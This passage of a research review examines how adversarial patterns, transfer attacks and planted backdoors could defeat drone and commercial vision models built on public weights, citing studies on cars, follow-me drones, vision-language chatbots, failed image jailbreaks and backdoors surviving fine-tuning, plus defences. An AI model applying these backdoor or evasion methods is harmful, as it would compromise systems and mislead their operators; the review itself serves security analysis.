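The decals hardly worked on detectors even in simulation, which is a more basic problem. The physical results are for RetinaNet, an open detector that Shrestha and colleagues had used to compute the decals. In simulation, the decal with the measured inks hid vehicles from RetinaNet about 5% of the time, compared with 3% for an ordinary printed marking of the same size. At a 5% success rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time even if printing did not weaken the decal. Shrestha and colleagues say their limit should not be cited as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

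Their simulation also helps explain why digital results are so often better. When they computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded against the pixel-labelling model. A single decal for every vehicle and view succeeded on only 42% of the same pictures, which is closer to what the crew of a painted tank could expect.

### Printed patterns on unseen detectors

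The outdoor tests on vehicles were white-box tests, so they do not measure what the army's adversary would face. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *VFACamou*, which computed camouflage for a shirt and trousers against Faster R-CNN. In digital tests, it hid the wearer from that detector 93% of the time and from seven others between 40% (YOLOv3) and 96% of the time.

They then printed the pattern on clothes, filmed a person wearing them from a drone and ran the video through five detectors, four of which they had not used to compute the pattern. They report that the attack remained strong as the wearer's pose, the angle and the distance changed, but the results appear only in a chart, and the paper does not give the drone's height. The simulated cameras used to compute the pattern were only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the method was not designed for a drone directly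 overhead. The success rate counts every frame in which a detector missed the person, and the paper does not give the same figure for ordinary clothes.

Only one of these six studies measures both losses together:

| Study | Real camera | Detector other than the one attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, RAND | Full-size Jeep, up to 120 m | No |
| Du and colleagues | Full-size cars, 40 and 60 m | No |
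| Woo and Lee | Same outdoor data as Du and colleagues | No |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Toy vehicles | In simulation only |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | No | Digital only |
| Yan and colleagues, *VFACamou* | One person, height not given | Yes, four |

A few tests outside this group also tried physical patterns on unseen detectors. The patterns Hoory and colleagues displayed on screens lost most of their effect, while those Lian and colleagues printed on sheets often kept theirs. None of these tests used a detector trained on private images, let alone a military detector.

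Without such tests, one can roughly estimate an attack's success rate by multiplying the losses. If a patch fools the surrogate in 90% of digital pictures, and transfer and printing each halve its success, it would fool the real target about 22% of the time. The true rate may be lower, because a physical loss that makes no difference in a white-box test can defeat a transferred attack. Suppose both detectors report vehicles that score above 0.5, and a digital patch fools both by lowering a tank's score to 0.05 on the surrogate and 0.40 on the target. If printing and distance then add 0.2 to each score, the surrogate still misses the tank at 0.25, but the target detects it at 0.60.

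The losses from switching models and from printing and filming a pattern may also overlap. A pattern that depends on fine detail is likely to fail both on another model and through a blurry camera, so one that transfers well may lose less effectiveness when printed. This would fit the finding by Mamede and colleagues that attacks computed to survive small rotations, shifts and changes of size transferred better between models. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for a vehicle seen from a drone.

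### Thermal cameras and radar

All of these patterns consist of visible colours, which some military sensors do not record. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off, which depends mainly on their temperature and surface material. Two inks of different colours can look the same in a thermal image if they are equally warm. Sunlight may heat dark areas more than light ones and leave a faint trace of the pattern, but the attacker did not design that trace to fool a detector. A patch computed on a public colour model could therefore fail against a thermal detector at night, even if the army built that detector from the same public weights.

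Those weights might still give the thermal detector weaknesses that the adversary could exploit with a different material. According to the Voronoi study, Zhu and colleagues made clothing patterned with aerogel, an insulating material, that fooled thermal detectors even when the wearer moved. An adversary would need to compute such a pattern for thermal images, preferably using a surrogate model trained on them. If the drone carried both kinds of camera, the vehicle might need two patterns that did not interfere with each other.

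Synthetic aperture radar differs even more from an ordinary camera, because it combines many radio echoes into a detailed picture of the ground. Zhang and colleagues at RAND state that a printed patch would not fool it. They instead simulated adding small metal reflectors to the centres of vehicles in radar images. The reflectors cut a detector's mAP from 0.57 to 0.32, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought it back to 0.56. The reflectors also appear as bright spots that could draw an analyst's attention. Because they work by changing the radar echo, an adversary could use them without knowing anything about the public model behind the detector.

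## Have transfer attacks worked on closed commercial products?

Attacks computed on public models have fooled closed commercial products, but their success rates vary widely. Printed patterns worked in only 2 of 30 combinations tried on the sign-recognition systems of new cars. Slightly altered digital photographs usually stopped commercial chatbots from recognising a celebrity. No published study appears to have tried a transfer attack on a fielded military vision model, so tests on commercial products are the closest available evidence.

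Like the army's adversary, someone attacking a closed product lacks the weights and the private training images, and can only guess at the architecture. The network is also only one part of the product, and other software may store or filter its output. But cars and chatbots are sold to the public, so an attacker can test several patterns and keep the one that works. Commercial products also tend to process images of things that are common in public datasets, such as people and stop signs, so a public surrogate should match them better than it would match a detector trained on thermal video of howitzers.

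### Four cars on a car park roof

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using signs computed without access to that system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how common the weakness is by trying three published attacks on four recent cars. To protect the manufacturers, they disclose only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

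The RP2, SIB and FTE attacks use printed stickers to hide a traffic sign from a detector. The group computed each attack on a YOLOv5 and on a Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. They drove each car past each sign three times, in bright sun, at 5 miles per hour. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car and sign | Does the car remember signs? | Patterns that hid the sign |
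|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successes were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. Each failed when computed on the other surrogate. The overall success rate was about 7%, compared with an average of 52% for transfer between models in the attacks' original papers. The transfer rates in those papers were also poor predictors of which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 90%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all of these four cars. RP2, one of the two attacks that succeeded, had the lowest reported rate, 19%.

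Every pattern worked on all three runs or on none. Three runs are too few to establish a 100% success rate, since a pattern that works 40% of the time would succeed on all three about one time in 16. Still, the results suggest that a pattern tends to defeat a given product consistently or hardly at all. An adversary who had to choose among the six stop-sign patterns at random, without testing them, would have had a one-in-three chance against Car 2. Someone who bought the car could have found a working pattern by running the full set of tests, which took a little over two hours per car.

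Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the group tested only one model from each of four.

### What happens if the product remembers?

Three of the cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded as if the sign were there.

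Memory makes it harder to hide an object and easier to create a false one. Suppose that the car has m separate chances to register a sign as it approaches, and that a pattern works on each with probability x, independently of the others. The chance that the pattern hides a real sign throughout is

xᵐ,

while the chance that a pattern designed to create a false sign succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

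With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these chances are 3% and 97%. The group applied a version of these formulas to printed stop-sign patterns filmed outdoors and tested on six open detectors it had not used as surrogates. The hiding attacks succeeded in 39% of frames on average, but in only 13% of simulated approaches when the system remembered its detections. With SIB's two kinds of pattern, the estimated success rate was 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for creating a false one. Similarly, it might be hard to hide a tank from a drone that remembered its detections, but easy to distract the drone with a decoy.

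Like RAND's estimate of one detection every 3.3 seconds, the formulas have the weakness of treating each chance of detection as independent. If a pattern fools a product from every distance, memory doesn't make the attack any harder. The memory explanation also fits the car results poorly, because the only car the attacks fooled has a memory and the only car without one resisted all six patterns. Differences between the cars' networks probably mattered more.

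The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, a distance a car covers in 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour but in less than four at 30. The slower car has far more chances to detect the sign and store it in memory.

### Drones that follow people

The closest commercial case to a military drone involves consumer drones that use tracking to follow and film a person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas and pointed them at three such drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. They computed the patterns on open tracking models, some of which used standard backbones such as ResNet.

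The user selects a person, and the tracker looks for the best match in each new frame and draws a box around it. The drone then moves to keep the box the same size. If the umbrella's pattern makes the tracker lock on to an area half as tall as the person, the drone halves its distance to restore the box's size. A drone 12 metres away would close to about 6 metres, within range of a net gun.

The attack worked on all three products, and the group's demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. This is surprising because the patterns had transferred poorly between open trackers. Patterns computed on the best surrogate scored only 18% on the other models, using a strict measure that averages success over many thresholds. A low score can still matter in flight, since shrinking the box even modestly brings the drone closer.

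The success may have little to do with shared weaknesses, though. The patterns that transferred best looked like a standing person, and a tracker following a person could lock on to a small picture of one. On the open trackers, an umbrella showing an ordinary photograph of the person scored 36%, while the basic computed patterns scored 34% against the models they were designed for. The photograph's score fell to 13% when both the person and the location were unfamiliar.

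*FlyTrap* shows that an adversary can attack tracking software, including the kind that follows whatever a pilot selects, as well as detectors. But the attack was designed for drones within about 20 metres of a person, and most military drones watch from much farther away. The attack would also be useless against a strike drone, which is already flying toward its target.

### Cloud services before 2022

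Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent altered digital images to the vision services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, more than would be practical to print and test from a moving car. They started from 200 photographs for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female. The services have surely changed since, but few other studies have separated the effects of so many of an attacker's choices on closed products.

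For object recognition, the group also tested random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by about 25 levels out of 255. They drew new noise until it fooled the surrogate, without using the surrogate's gradients:

| Service | Average error rate over all attacks | Error rate with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23% | 39% |
| Baidu | 19% | 37% |
| AWS | 7% | 17% |
| Alibaba | 6% | 25% |

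The noise did better than the average attack on every service, partly because it was larger than several of the attacks, which deliberately make the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Mao and colleagues found that success depended strongly on the total size of the change across the image, and much less on the largest change to any one pixel. But the noise's success also means that some of these errors came from degrading the picture and needn't reflect a weakness shared with the surrogate. The error rates also include mistakes that the services would have made on clean photographs.

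The four services can't be ranked by these figures. Each uses its own labels, and the group had to decide by hand which ones counted as correct. The group also ignored labels below 50% confidence for Google and AWS, but only those below 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

Several laboratory findings did not hold on the cloud services. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates usually work better, but ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers were about equally good surrogates for object recognition. Attacks built on a 16-layer VGG network caused about 8 percentage points more errors than those built on versions with 11, 13 or 19 layers. An earlier study had found that attacks from the VGG family transferred best, but no family was consistently best in these tests. Attacks did not reliably transfer better when the surrogate's raw score for the wrong answer exceeded its other scores by a wider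 margin, but they did when the margin between its final probabilities was wider.

Attacks that took a single large step still transferred better than those that took many small ones. Starting the surrogate from public ImageNet weights had a small, inconsistent effect. It reduced errors in object recognition by about 2 points and increased them in the face task by 1 to 2 points.

The choice of service explained about 64% of the variation in error rates for object recognition, and the attack method another 24%. The surrogate's pretraining, training data and depth together explained less than 2%. The comparison used only ResNet surrogates, and none of the attackers knew the target's exact backbone, so it is weak evidence of how much finding that backbone would help. The results suggest that an attacker without that knowledge gains more from choosing a good attack than from refining the surrogate.

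### Chatbots that see the wrong person

Much stronger results came in May 2026. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used several public versions of CLIP to alter photographs, then showed them to commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

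The method uses techniques that researchers have known for years. It resembles the targeted feature attack by Lei and colleagues, but matches the features of the chosen picture in all the CLIP models at once. It changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 and, like CW–EOT, varies the image slightly at random during the search.

In the most systematic test, the group took photographs of ten celebrities and altered each one to resemble each of the other nine. They then asked four models who was in the picture:

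| Model | Named the attacker's choice | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 49% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 84% |

The right-hand column, which counts untargeted success, is closer to the problem of hiding a tank, but it includes any celebrities that a model would have failed to name in the original photograph. In a smaller test with a better control, all six models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, then reversed their choice after the group altered the cheap watch to resemble a Rolex.

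Another test is less convincing, because the models may have detected the alteration itself. The group altered eight famous historical photographs to match the words "fake news", and the models then labeled them fake between 38% and 100% of the time. But when the researchers showed some of the models an original and its altered copy and asked which was manipulated, the models chose correctly.

The attack almost never made a model name the chosen celebrity with changes of up to 4 levels. Pictures of medicine boxes needed changes of up to 32 levels, probably because the models could still read the labels. For the same reason, altering only the photograph in a news article failed on every model, while altering the whole page, including the text, often worked. The group also chose the pairs of pictures by hand, and the noise was sometimes visible. All the images were digital, so nobody knows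 how much of the effect would survive being printed and photographed.

### Why did image jailbreaks fail to transfer?

Two years earlier, a large attempt to attack similar models had mostly failed. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to create jailbreaks, in this case images that make a model help with harmful requests. They tested more than 40 open models and no closed products. Every image worked on the model it was computed on, but almost none worked on another model, even one with the same vision backbone. Computing an image on eight models at once didn't help either.

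Jailbreaks transferred only between models that were nearly identical. When models shared all their starting weights and much of their training data, a jailbreak made for one raised the rate of harmful, useful answers on another from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 88% on the model it was made for. Transfer weakened as the target received more training. Using eight models very similar to the target together was enough to produce a strong attack in most cases.

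Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Imagine two networks that give identical answers to every image but arrange their internal features along different directions. A change to the image affects both in exactly the same way. Now suppose that someone adds a change directly to the internal features. If one network's arrangement is a random rotation of the other's, the best change for the first network keeps, on average, only a fraction

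√(2/(πH))

of its effect on the second, where H is the number of features. For 4,096 features this is about 1.2%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. In an experiment with ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starts, changes to the image transferred well, while changes to internal layers mostly did not.

A vision-language model passes features from its vision backbone through a connector into a language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image therefore acts on the language model like a change to its internal features, and that image attacks fail to transfer because each model arranges those features differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training the connector in two stages instead of one was enough to stop transfer, even between models with identical starting weights.

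This can't be the whole explanation, because the altered celebrity photographs also passed through connectors and still transferred. The attacker's goal probably makes the difference. If an altered picture gives the backbone the features of Elon Musk, any connector that works properly will pass on "Elon Musk". A jailbreak has to push the language model into a state that ordinary pictures never produce, and nothing in training makes different connectors process such a picture alike. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues similarly attribute their success to visual features that many models share. But the two studies used different models and methods, so comparing them is not a controlled test of this explanation.

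Hiding a tank from a detector is much more like making a model misidentify a celebrity than like jailbreaking one. An army's retrained detection head plays a role similar to the connector's, so a pattern that gives a tank the features of an empty field should still work with the retrained head, much as feature attacks still worked in the fine-tuning experiments.

### One component, many customers

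When a manufacturer sells one vision module to dozens of drone makers, as some Ukrainian firms do, an adversary has good reason to put a lot of effort into attacking that module. A pattern that defeats the module will probably defeat it in every drone that uses the same weights and a similar camera. If the manufacturer also sells the module to civilians, the adversary can buy one and test patterns on it, as anyone could with Car 2. The adversary would then need to find only one pattern that works, and would not have to rely on a surrogate's average transfer rate.

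The same set of attacks can work on products from different companies. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues made 100 images by altering ten explicit photographs to resemble toys. Two commercial nudity filters let them through, and image generators from three companies then redrew most of them as cartoons. These products may have similar weaknesses because their developers trained them on similar pictures from the web. The cars' weaknesses were much less alike. No pattern worked on more than one car, and the two that hid the stop sign from Car 2 did not affect Car 1.

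The software around the network can also make an attack fail. A drone that combines detections over several seconds gives a hiding pattern more chances to fail. A filter might also reject images with obvious noise, though a bold painted pattern would look different from the faint noise in these tests. Private training data could make the drone's network rely on cues that the surrogate never learned. That may be why most of the patterns failed on the cars. But the manufacturers don't disclose their data or networks, so the tests cannot separate the effect of private data from that of an unfamiliar architecture.

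## Can weaknesses be planted in public weights before a military adopts them?

Researchers have planted weaknesses in pretrained backbones that still worked after fine-tuning for a new task. In one 2026 test, the planted weakness succeeded on 87% of aerial pictures after full fine-tuning. But the attacker usually has to guess the later task fairly well, and nobody appears to have reported such an attack on a fielded military model.

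The attacks in earlier sections exploit weaknesses that nobody intended. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) liken these to bugs and contrast them with a backdoor, a hidden response that somebody trains into a model on purpose. A backdoored detector would find tanks normally unless a chosen pattern, the trigger, appeared in the picture. Neither kind of attack requires seeing the army's final model. An adversary can look for an accidental weakness after the army has chosen its backbone, but it must plant a backdoor before the army downloads the file. The advantage of a backdoor is that the adversary chooses the trigger, which can be as plain as a yellow sticky note. A plain shape should survive printing and distance better than a computed pattern of 32,000 coloured cells.

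### Why doesn't fine-tuning erase a backdoor?

The army's own pictures do not contain the trigger, so fine-tuning has little reason to change the network's response to it. In the linear detector, fine-tuning moves the weights only along the directions of the training images, so a trigger that adds a pattern t at right angles to all of them keeps its full effect:

v·(x + t) − v·x = v·t = w·t,

where w and v are the weights before and after fine-tuning. Even if training also shrank every weight by one part in 10,000 per step, 37% of the effect would remain after 10,000 steps.

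In a deep network, the response to the trigger also has to lead to an answer, and the army usually replaces the layers that give answers. Gu and colleagues tested this with a backdoored Faster R-CNN that read American traffic signs. A yellow square the size of a Post-it note made it label 90% of stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was within a point of an honest network's. They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs and left the convolutional layers alone:

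| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13 percentage points and the clean network's by 2.5. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract apparently refers to the strengthened backdoor, which also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs and so might have made a careful user suspicious. Some neurons that had fired only for the trigger in the American network still fired only for it in the Swedish one. The new last layers had been trained without those neurons active, so their response was probably close to arbitrary. The trigger therefore causes mistakes, but the attacker has little control over them.

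Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, kept control of the answer by making the trigger imitate a real object. Their altered backbone B′ behaves like the original B on ordinary pictures, but gives any picture with the trigger nearly the same features as an example picture r:

B′(x) ≈ B(x), but B′(x with the trigger) ≈ B′(r).

In Lei and colleagues' targeted attack, if the image r shows a truck, any new head that labels r correctly will also label images containing the trigger as trucks. With the backbone frozen, a white square in the corner of the image produced the attacker's chosen label 95% to 99.7% of the time across six pairs of datasets. The method worked equally well on public backbones from Google and OpenAI.

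The attack's success depends heavily on the example picture. One photograph of a truck gave 99.7% success, but two others gave 11.6% and 0.2%, compared with 10.4% for the same square on a clean backbone. The new classifier had mislabeled those two trucks, so imitating them did not work. When Jia and colleagues used all three photographs together, success returned to 99.2%, so an attacker can guard against a bad choice by using several.

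### A backdoor that needs two keys

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack on users who adapt a backbone through visual prompt learning, which leaves its weights unchanged. The user trains a border of coloured pixels to put around every image and assigns some of the backbone's existing answers to the new classes. The backdoor works only when both the user's border and the attacker's trigger, a white square, are present. On ImageNet, without a border, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 0.10% of the time, the same as on a clean backbone. Testing the public file with white squares alone would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

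Once users had trained their borders, the attack succeeded about 97% to 99% of the time on everyday photographs, house numbers and satellite images. The attacker never saw the user's border but had pictures from the same dataset. Pictures from a different collection of everyday objects worked almost as well, at 98%. When the attacker prepared the backbone with photographs of faces instead, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, but the user's model classified only 11.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, too few for anyone to keep using it.

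The poisoned backbones were also much better than clean ones at the user's task, because the attacker had trained them on similar pictures. A poisoned ResNet-50 reached 95% accuracy on satellite images, compared with 76% for a clean one, so a team choosing between them by results would have picked the poisoned one. Its accuracy on ImageNet was lower than the clean model's, at 72% compared with 76%, so checking it against the published score might have exposed it. Unexpectedly high accuracy on military targets is also some reason to distrust an unofficial backbone.

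### What if the army retrains everything?

BadBone keeps the backbone frozen, so it does not test fine-tuning. Older backdoors often failed when users retrained every layer. *TrojanZoo* (2020) reports that one attack's success dropped by 62.5% between partial and full fine-tuning, although two others held up better. *Context is the Key* (2024) states that fine-tuning for long enough will remove a backdoor. In its experiments, this happened on simpler tasks, such as removing rain from pictures.

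*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case that fine-tuning removes backdoors. In the paper's tests of full fine-tuning, some earlier attacks succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time, but its new backdoor lies dormant in the released file and becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data. With a ResNet-50 and a dataset of aerial scenes, the trigger produced the answer "parking lot" 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards.

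The attacker in this experiment prepares the backbone with pictures of the kind the victim will use, so that it learns the ordinary task along with the backdoor. The better it had learned that task, the more of the backdoor survived (the correlation was 0.54). A backbone that already does the job probably needs less changing. The advantage therefore depends on anticipating the job, as the last row of this table shows:

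| Attack | What the victim trained | Attacker's pictures | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | New classifier, backbone frozen | One example that the classifier recognised | 95–99.7% |
| BadBone | Border of pixels, backbone frozen | Same dataset as the victim's | 97–99% |
| Poison-then-Hide | All weights | Same aerial dataset | 87% |
| Poison-then-Hide | All weights | Different aerial dataset | 40–87%, depending on the backbone |
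| Poison-then-Hide | All weights | House numbers, for a victim reading handwritten digits | 0.04% |

In the last case, both sides used the digits 0 to 9, and changing from photographed to handwritten digits was enough to defeat the attack. Public aerial photographs might resemble an army's colour drone video closely enough for a backdoor to survive, but they look much less like thermal video.

Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning in models that control robots. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor confined to the parts of a network that fine-tuning changes least. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in 79.8% of real-world robot tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier attack. Ban and Dong had previously found that accidental weaknesses in little-changed layers also tend to outlast fine-tuning.

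None of this shows that a backdoor would work on the army's detector. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) explains that a trigger learned for classification tends to lose its effect when the backbone is reused for another task, such as detection, and proposes a backdoor designed to survive the change. An army that starts from a complete COCO detector does not change the type of task, so it would lose that protection. The triggers are also a problem for the attacker. The Poison-then-Hide trigger covers the whole picture, which a vehicle cannot do, and the white squares in the other two studies sit at a fixed place in the image. Gu and colleagues photographed a real sticker on a stop sign, but they tested it on the original network, not the retrained one.

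### Can anyone find a backdoor by inspecting the weights?

A backdoor is hard to spot because the model still passes ordinary accuracy tests and its weights are just millions of numbers. Neural Cleanse, a standard detection tool, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any picture to a given class. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. It missed all three BadEncoder classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested, although one scored 1.94 against a threshold of 2. It also missed all six BadBone models. It flagged one of five fine-tuned Poison-then-Hide models, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

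Other tools did better in some tests. MNTD, which learns from hundreds of clean and backdoored models, was no better than guessing on BadEncoder classifiers but reliably detected BadBone in one of three backbone designs. CLIP-Inspector, built for a single family of models, flagged all five CLIP models that Jin and colleagues had backdoored. These scores come from very small samples, and they probably understate what defenders can do, since researchers who propose a new attack have good reason to design it to evade existing detectors.

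A public competition is a fairer test because the people who build the tampering detectors do not choose the attacks. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set up one such competition, TrojAI, and NIST runs its evaluations. Lohn (2021) found no other competition for detecting tampering in pretrained models when he reviewed the field in *Poison in the Well*. At the time, TrojAI used only the simplest image models, so success in it would have been weak evidence that a detector could find tampering in a retrained YOLO model on a drone.

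A network that passes testing as downloaded may still contain a hidden behaviour. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer such as the Jetson, by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite several studies in which compression itself triggers the hidden behaviour. An army would therefore have to test the compressed version it deploys.

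### Poisoned wells and ordinary hacking

Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that shared datasets, software libraries and pretrained models let one act of tampering reach many users. In one example, an attacker exploits a flaw in how some libraries shrink images, so that a photograph of a university campus reaches the model as a picture of a triceratops. Retraining the model would not stop this attack, because the flaw is in the software around it. Lohn wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to list the components their critical systems use most, and a trusted body to keep known-good copies.

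Researchers at the AI Now Institute, an American policy group, argue more broadly in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that using commercial foundation models, large models trained for many purposes, gives adversaries more ways into military systems, and that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from such models. Separation would remove this route for backdoors, but it suits intelligence agencies and large contractors better than a small drone company with a few thousand pictures, which could hardly afford to replace everything it borrows.

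Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, doubt that adversaries will bother with sophisticated mathematics. They argue that cyberattacks on AI systems are "often more practical", provided that the attacker has access to the computers. Getting that access is much of the difficulty, but public model files can provide it. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, that could run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded them. Others turned up in 2025. Such code could copy the army's footage or its final weights, and the adversary could use the weights to compute white-box attacks. The adversary would then not need to guess the army's task or design an attack that survives fine-tuning.

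The clearest precedents for planted code reaching a military user also come from software. According to Lohn, an undergraduate uploaded packages in 2016 with names resembling those of popular ones, and the code reached 23 US government accounts and two military ones. Russia and China have repeatedly tampered with software before it reached its users.

### Who downloads the poisoned file?

An adversary that plants a backdoor in public weights cannot choose who adopts them. If it publishes a poisoned backbone under its own name, a military will probably never notice it among thousands of others. The military is much more likely to use the official YOLO weights, so the adversary would have to break into the maker's systems, tamper with the download or pass off a copy as the original. A backdoor in weights that popular would also end up in the products of allies and neutral companies, and perhaps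 in the adversary's own drones. Anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against any of these systems.

A model's popularity may not mean that more people inspect its file. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained models. One model's file did not match its published fingerprint, a code computed from the file so that users can detect changes. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The model's author had probably just forgotten to update the fingerprint. Another 22 models had no fingerprint at all. Practices have changed since, but a matching fingerprint only shows that the file is the one its publisher released, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that was there from the start.

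Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, treats dormant backdoors as a strategic weapon that states could put in place long before a war. In one of his scenarios, the trigger is a visual pattern on the adversary's vehicles, which the army's testers would never see in peacetime. His four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study on doses of the drug warfarin. None involves a military system or a backdoor planted in a vision model's weights.

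No case is known, but this is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for most weapons. A model with an untriggered backdoor appears to work normally, and an army that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep quiet. There would also be no known case if no state had tried, and a state that can already break into its opponent's computers may have little need to.

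## What can a defender do about inherited weaknesses, and at what cost?

An army can avoid most of the weakness that comes with public weights by training its network from random weights instead. This usually lowers accuracy when images are scarce, though one method from 2020 recovered the lost accuracy on small sets of photographs. Other defences include training the model to resist attacks and keeping its details from the attacker. Most of the tests used image classifiers and slight changes to the whole picture, so nobody knows how well these defences would protect a drone's detector from a painted pattern.

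### Replacing the public weights

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, measured what an owner gains by discarding the public weights. They used an attack that other researchers had designed for models with only a retrained head. It looks for a small change δ that will

minimise ‖B(x + δ) − t‖²,

where B(x + δ) is the backbone's list of features for the altered image, and t is a list with 1,000 in first place and zeros everywhere else. The attack therefore pushes one feature as high as it can and suppresses the others. Chin and colleagues computed it on a public ImageNet model and tried it on classifiers of dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. These are the averages over the five tasks for a ResNet-18:

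| How the owner trained the classifier | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, new head only | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Public weights, full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Random weights | 67.9% | 5.5% |
| Random weights, imitating the public features | 81.7% | 6.9% |

The attack also fooled fully fine-tuned models, although its success ranged from 14% on flowers to 89% on dogs. It could change each pixel by up to 40% of its range, but the models trained from random weights still recognised about 95% of the pictures they had recognised before. Most of the errors it caused in the other models must therefore have come from the public weights rather than from ruined pictures.

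The last row of the table is the group's own defence. The owner starts a new network from random weights and trains it to

minimise L(f(x), y) + λ Σ ‖fₗ(x) − pₗ(x)‖², summed over several layers l,

where fₗ(x) and pₗ(x) are the features that the new network and the public one compute at layer l, and λ sets how much the imitation counts. The new network learns to agree with the public one on the owner's training pictures, but it can differ on any other input, including an adversarial one. To prevent too close a copy, Chin and colleagues randomly dropped a tenth of the features during training and averaged the weights from many late stages of training. Without these two steps, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. When the network imitated the public features and also started from the public weights, it succeeded 74% of the time.

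The main drawback is longer training, which takes 90,000 steps from random weights compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. With only a third of the training images, the imitating network still averaged 73% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 75% for the best fine-tuning method and 39% for ordinary training from random weights. It lost the most accuracy on dog photographs, probably because they come from ImageNet and the public weights already suited them. An army with tens of thousands of labelled frames may not need the method, since He and colleagues found that pretraining no longer improved a detector's accuracy at 10,000 images.

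An adversary that suspected this defence could train its own imitation of the same public network and use it to develop an attack. Chin and colleagues did not test this. A network with new weights would also still rely on the cues that any network would learn from similar pictures. Bai and colleagues' aerial patterns probably exploited those cues.

### Starting from robust weights

An army could instead download a backbone already hardened by adversarial training. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, by Hua, Gu and colleagues, compared such robust backbones with ordinary ones under six kinds of fine-tuning, all of which included adversarial examples of the new task. With ordinary weights, every method that trained only a small part of the network scored below 20% accuracy under attack on Caltech256, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects. With robust weights,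 most of those methods averaged about 50% to 55% across Caltech256 and CIFAR-10. A CLIP backbone pretrained on far more pictures, but without adversarial training, was no better than an ordinary ImageNet one.

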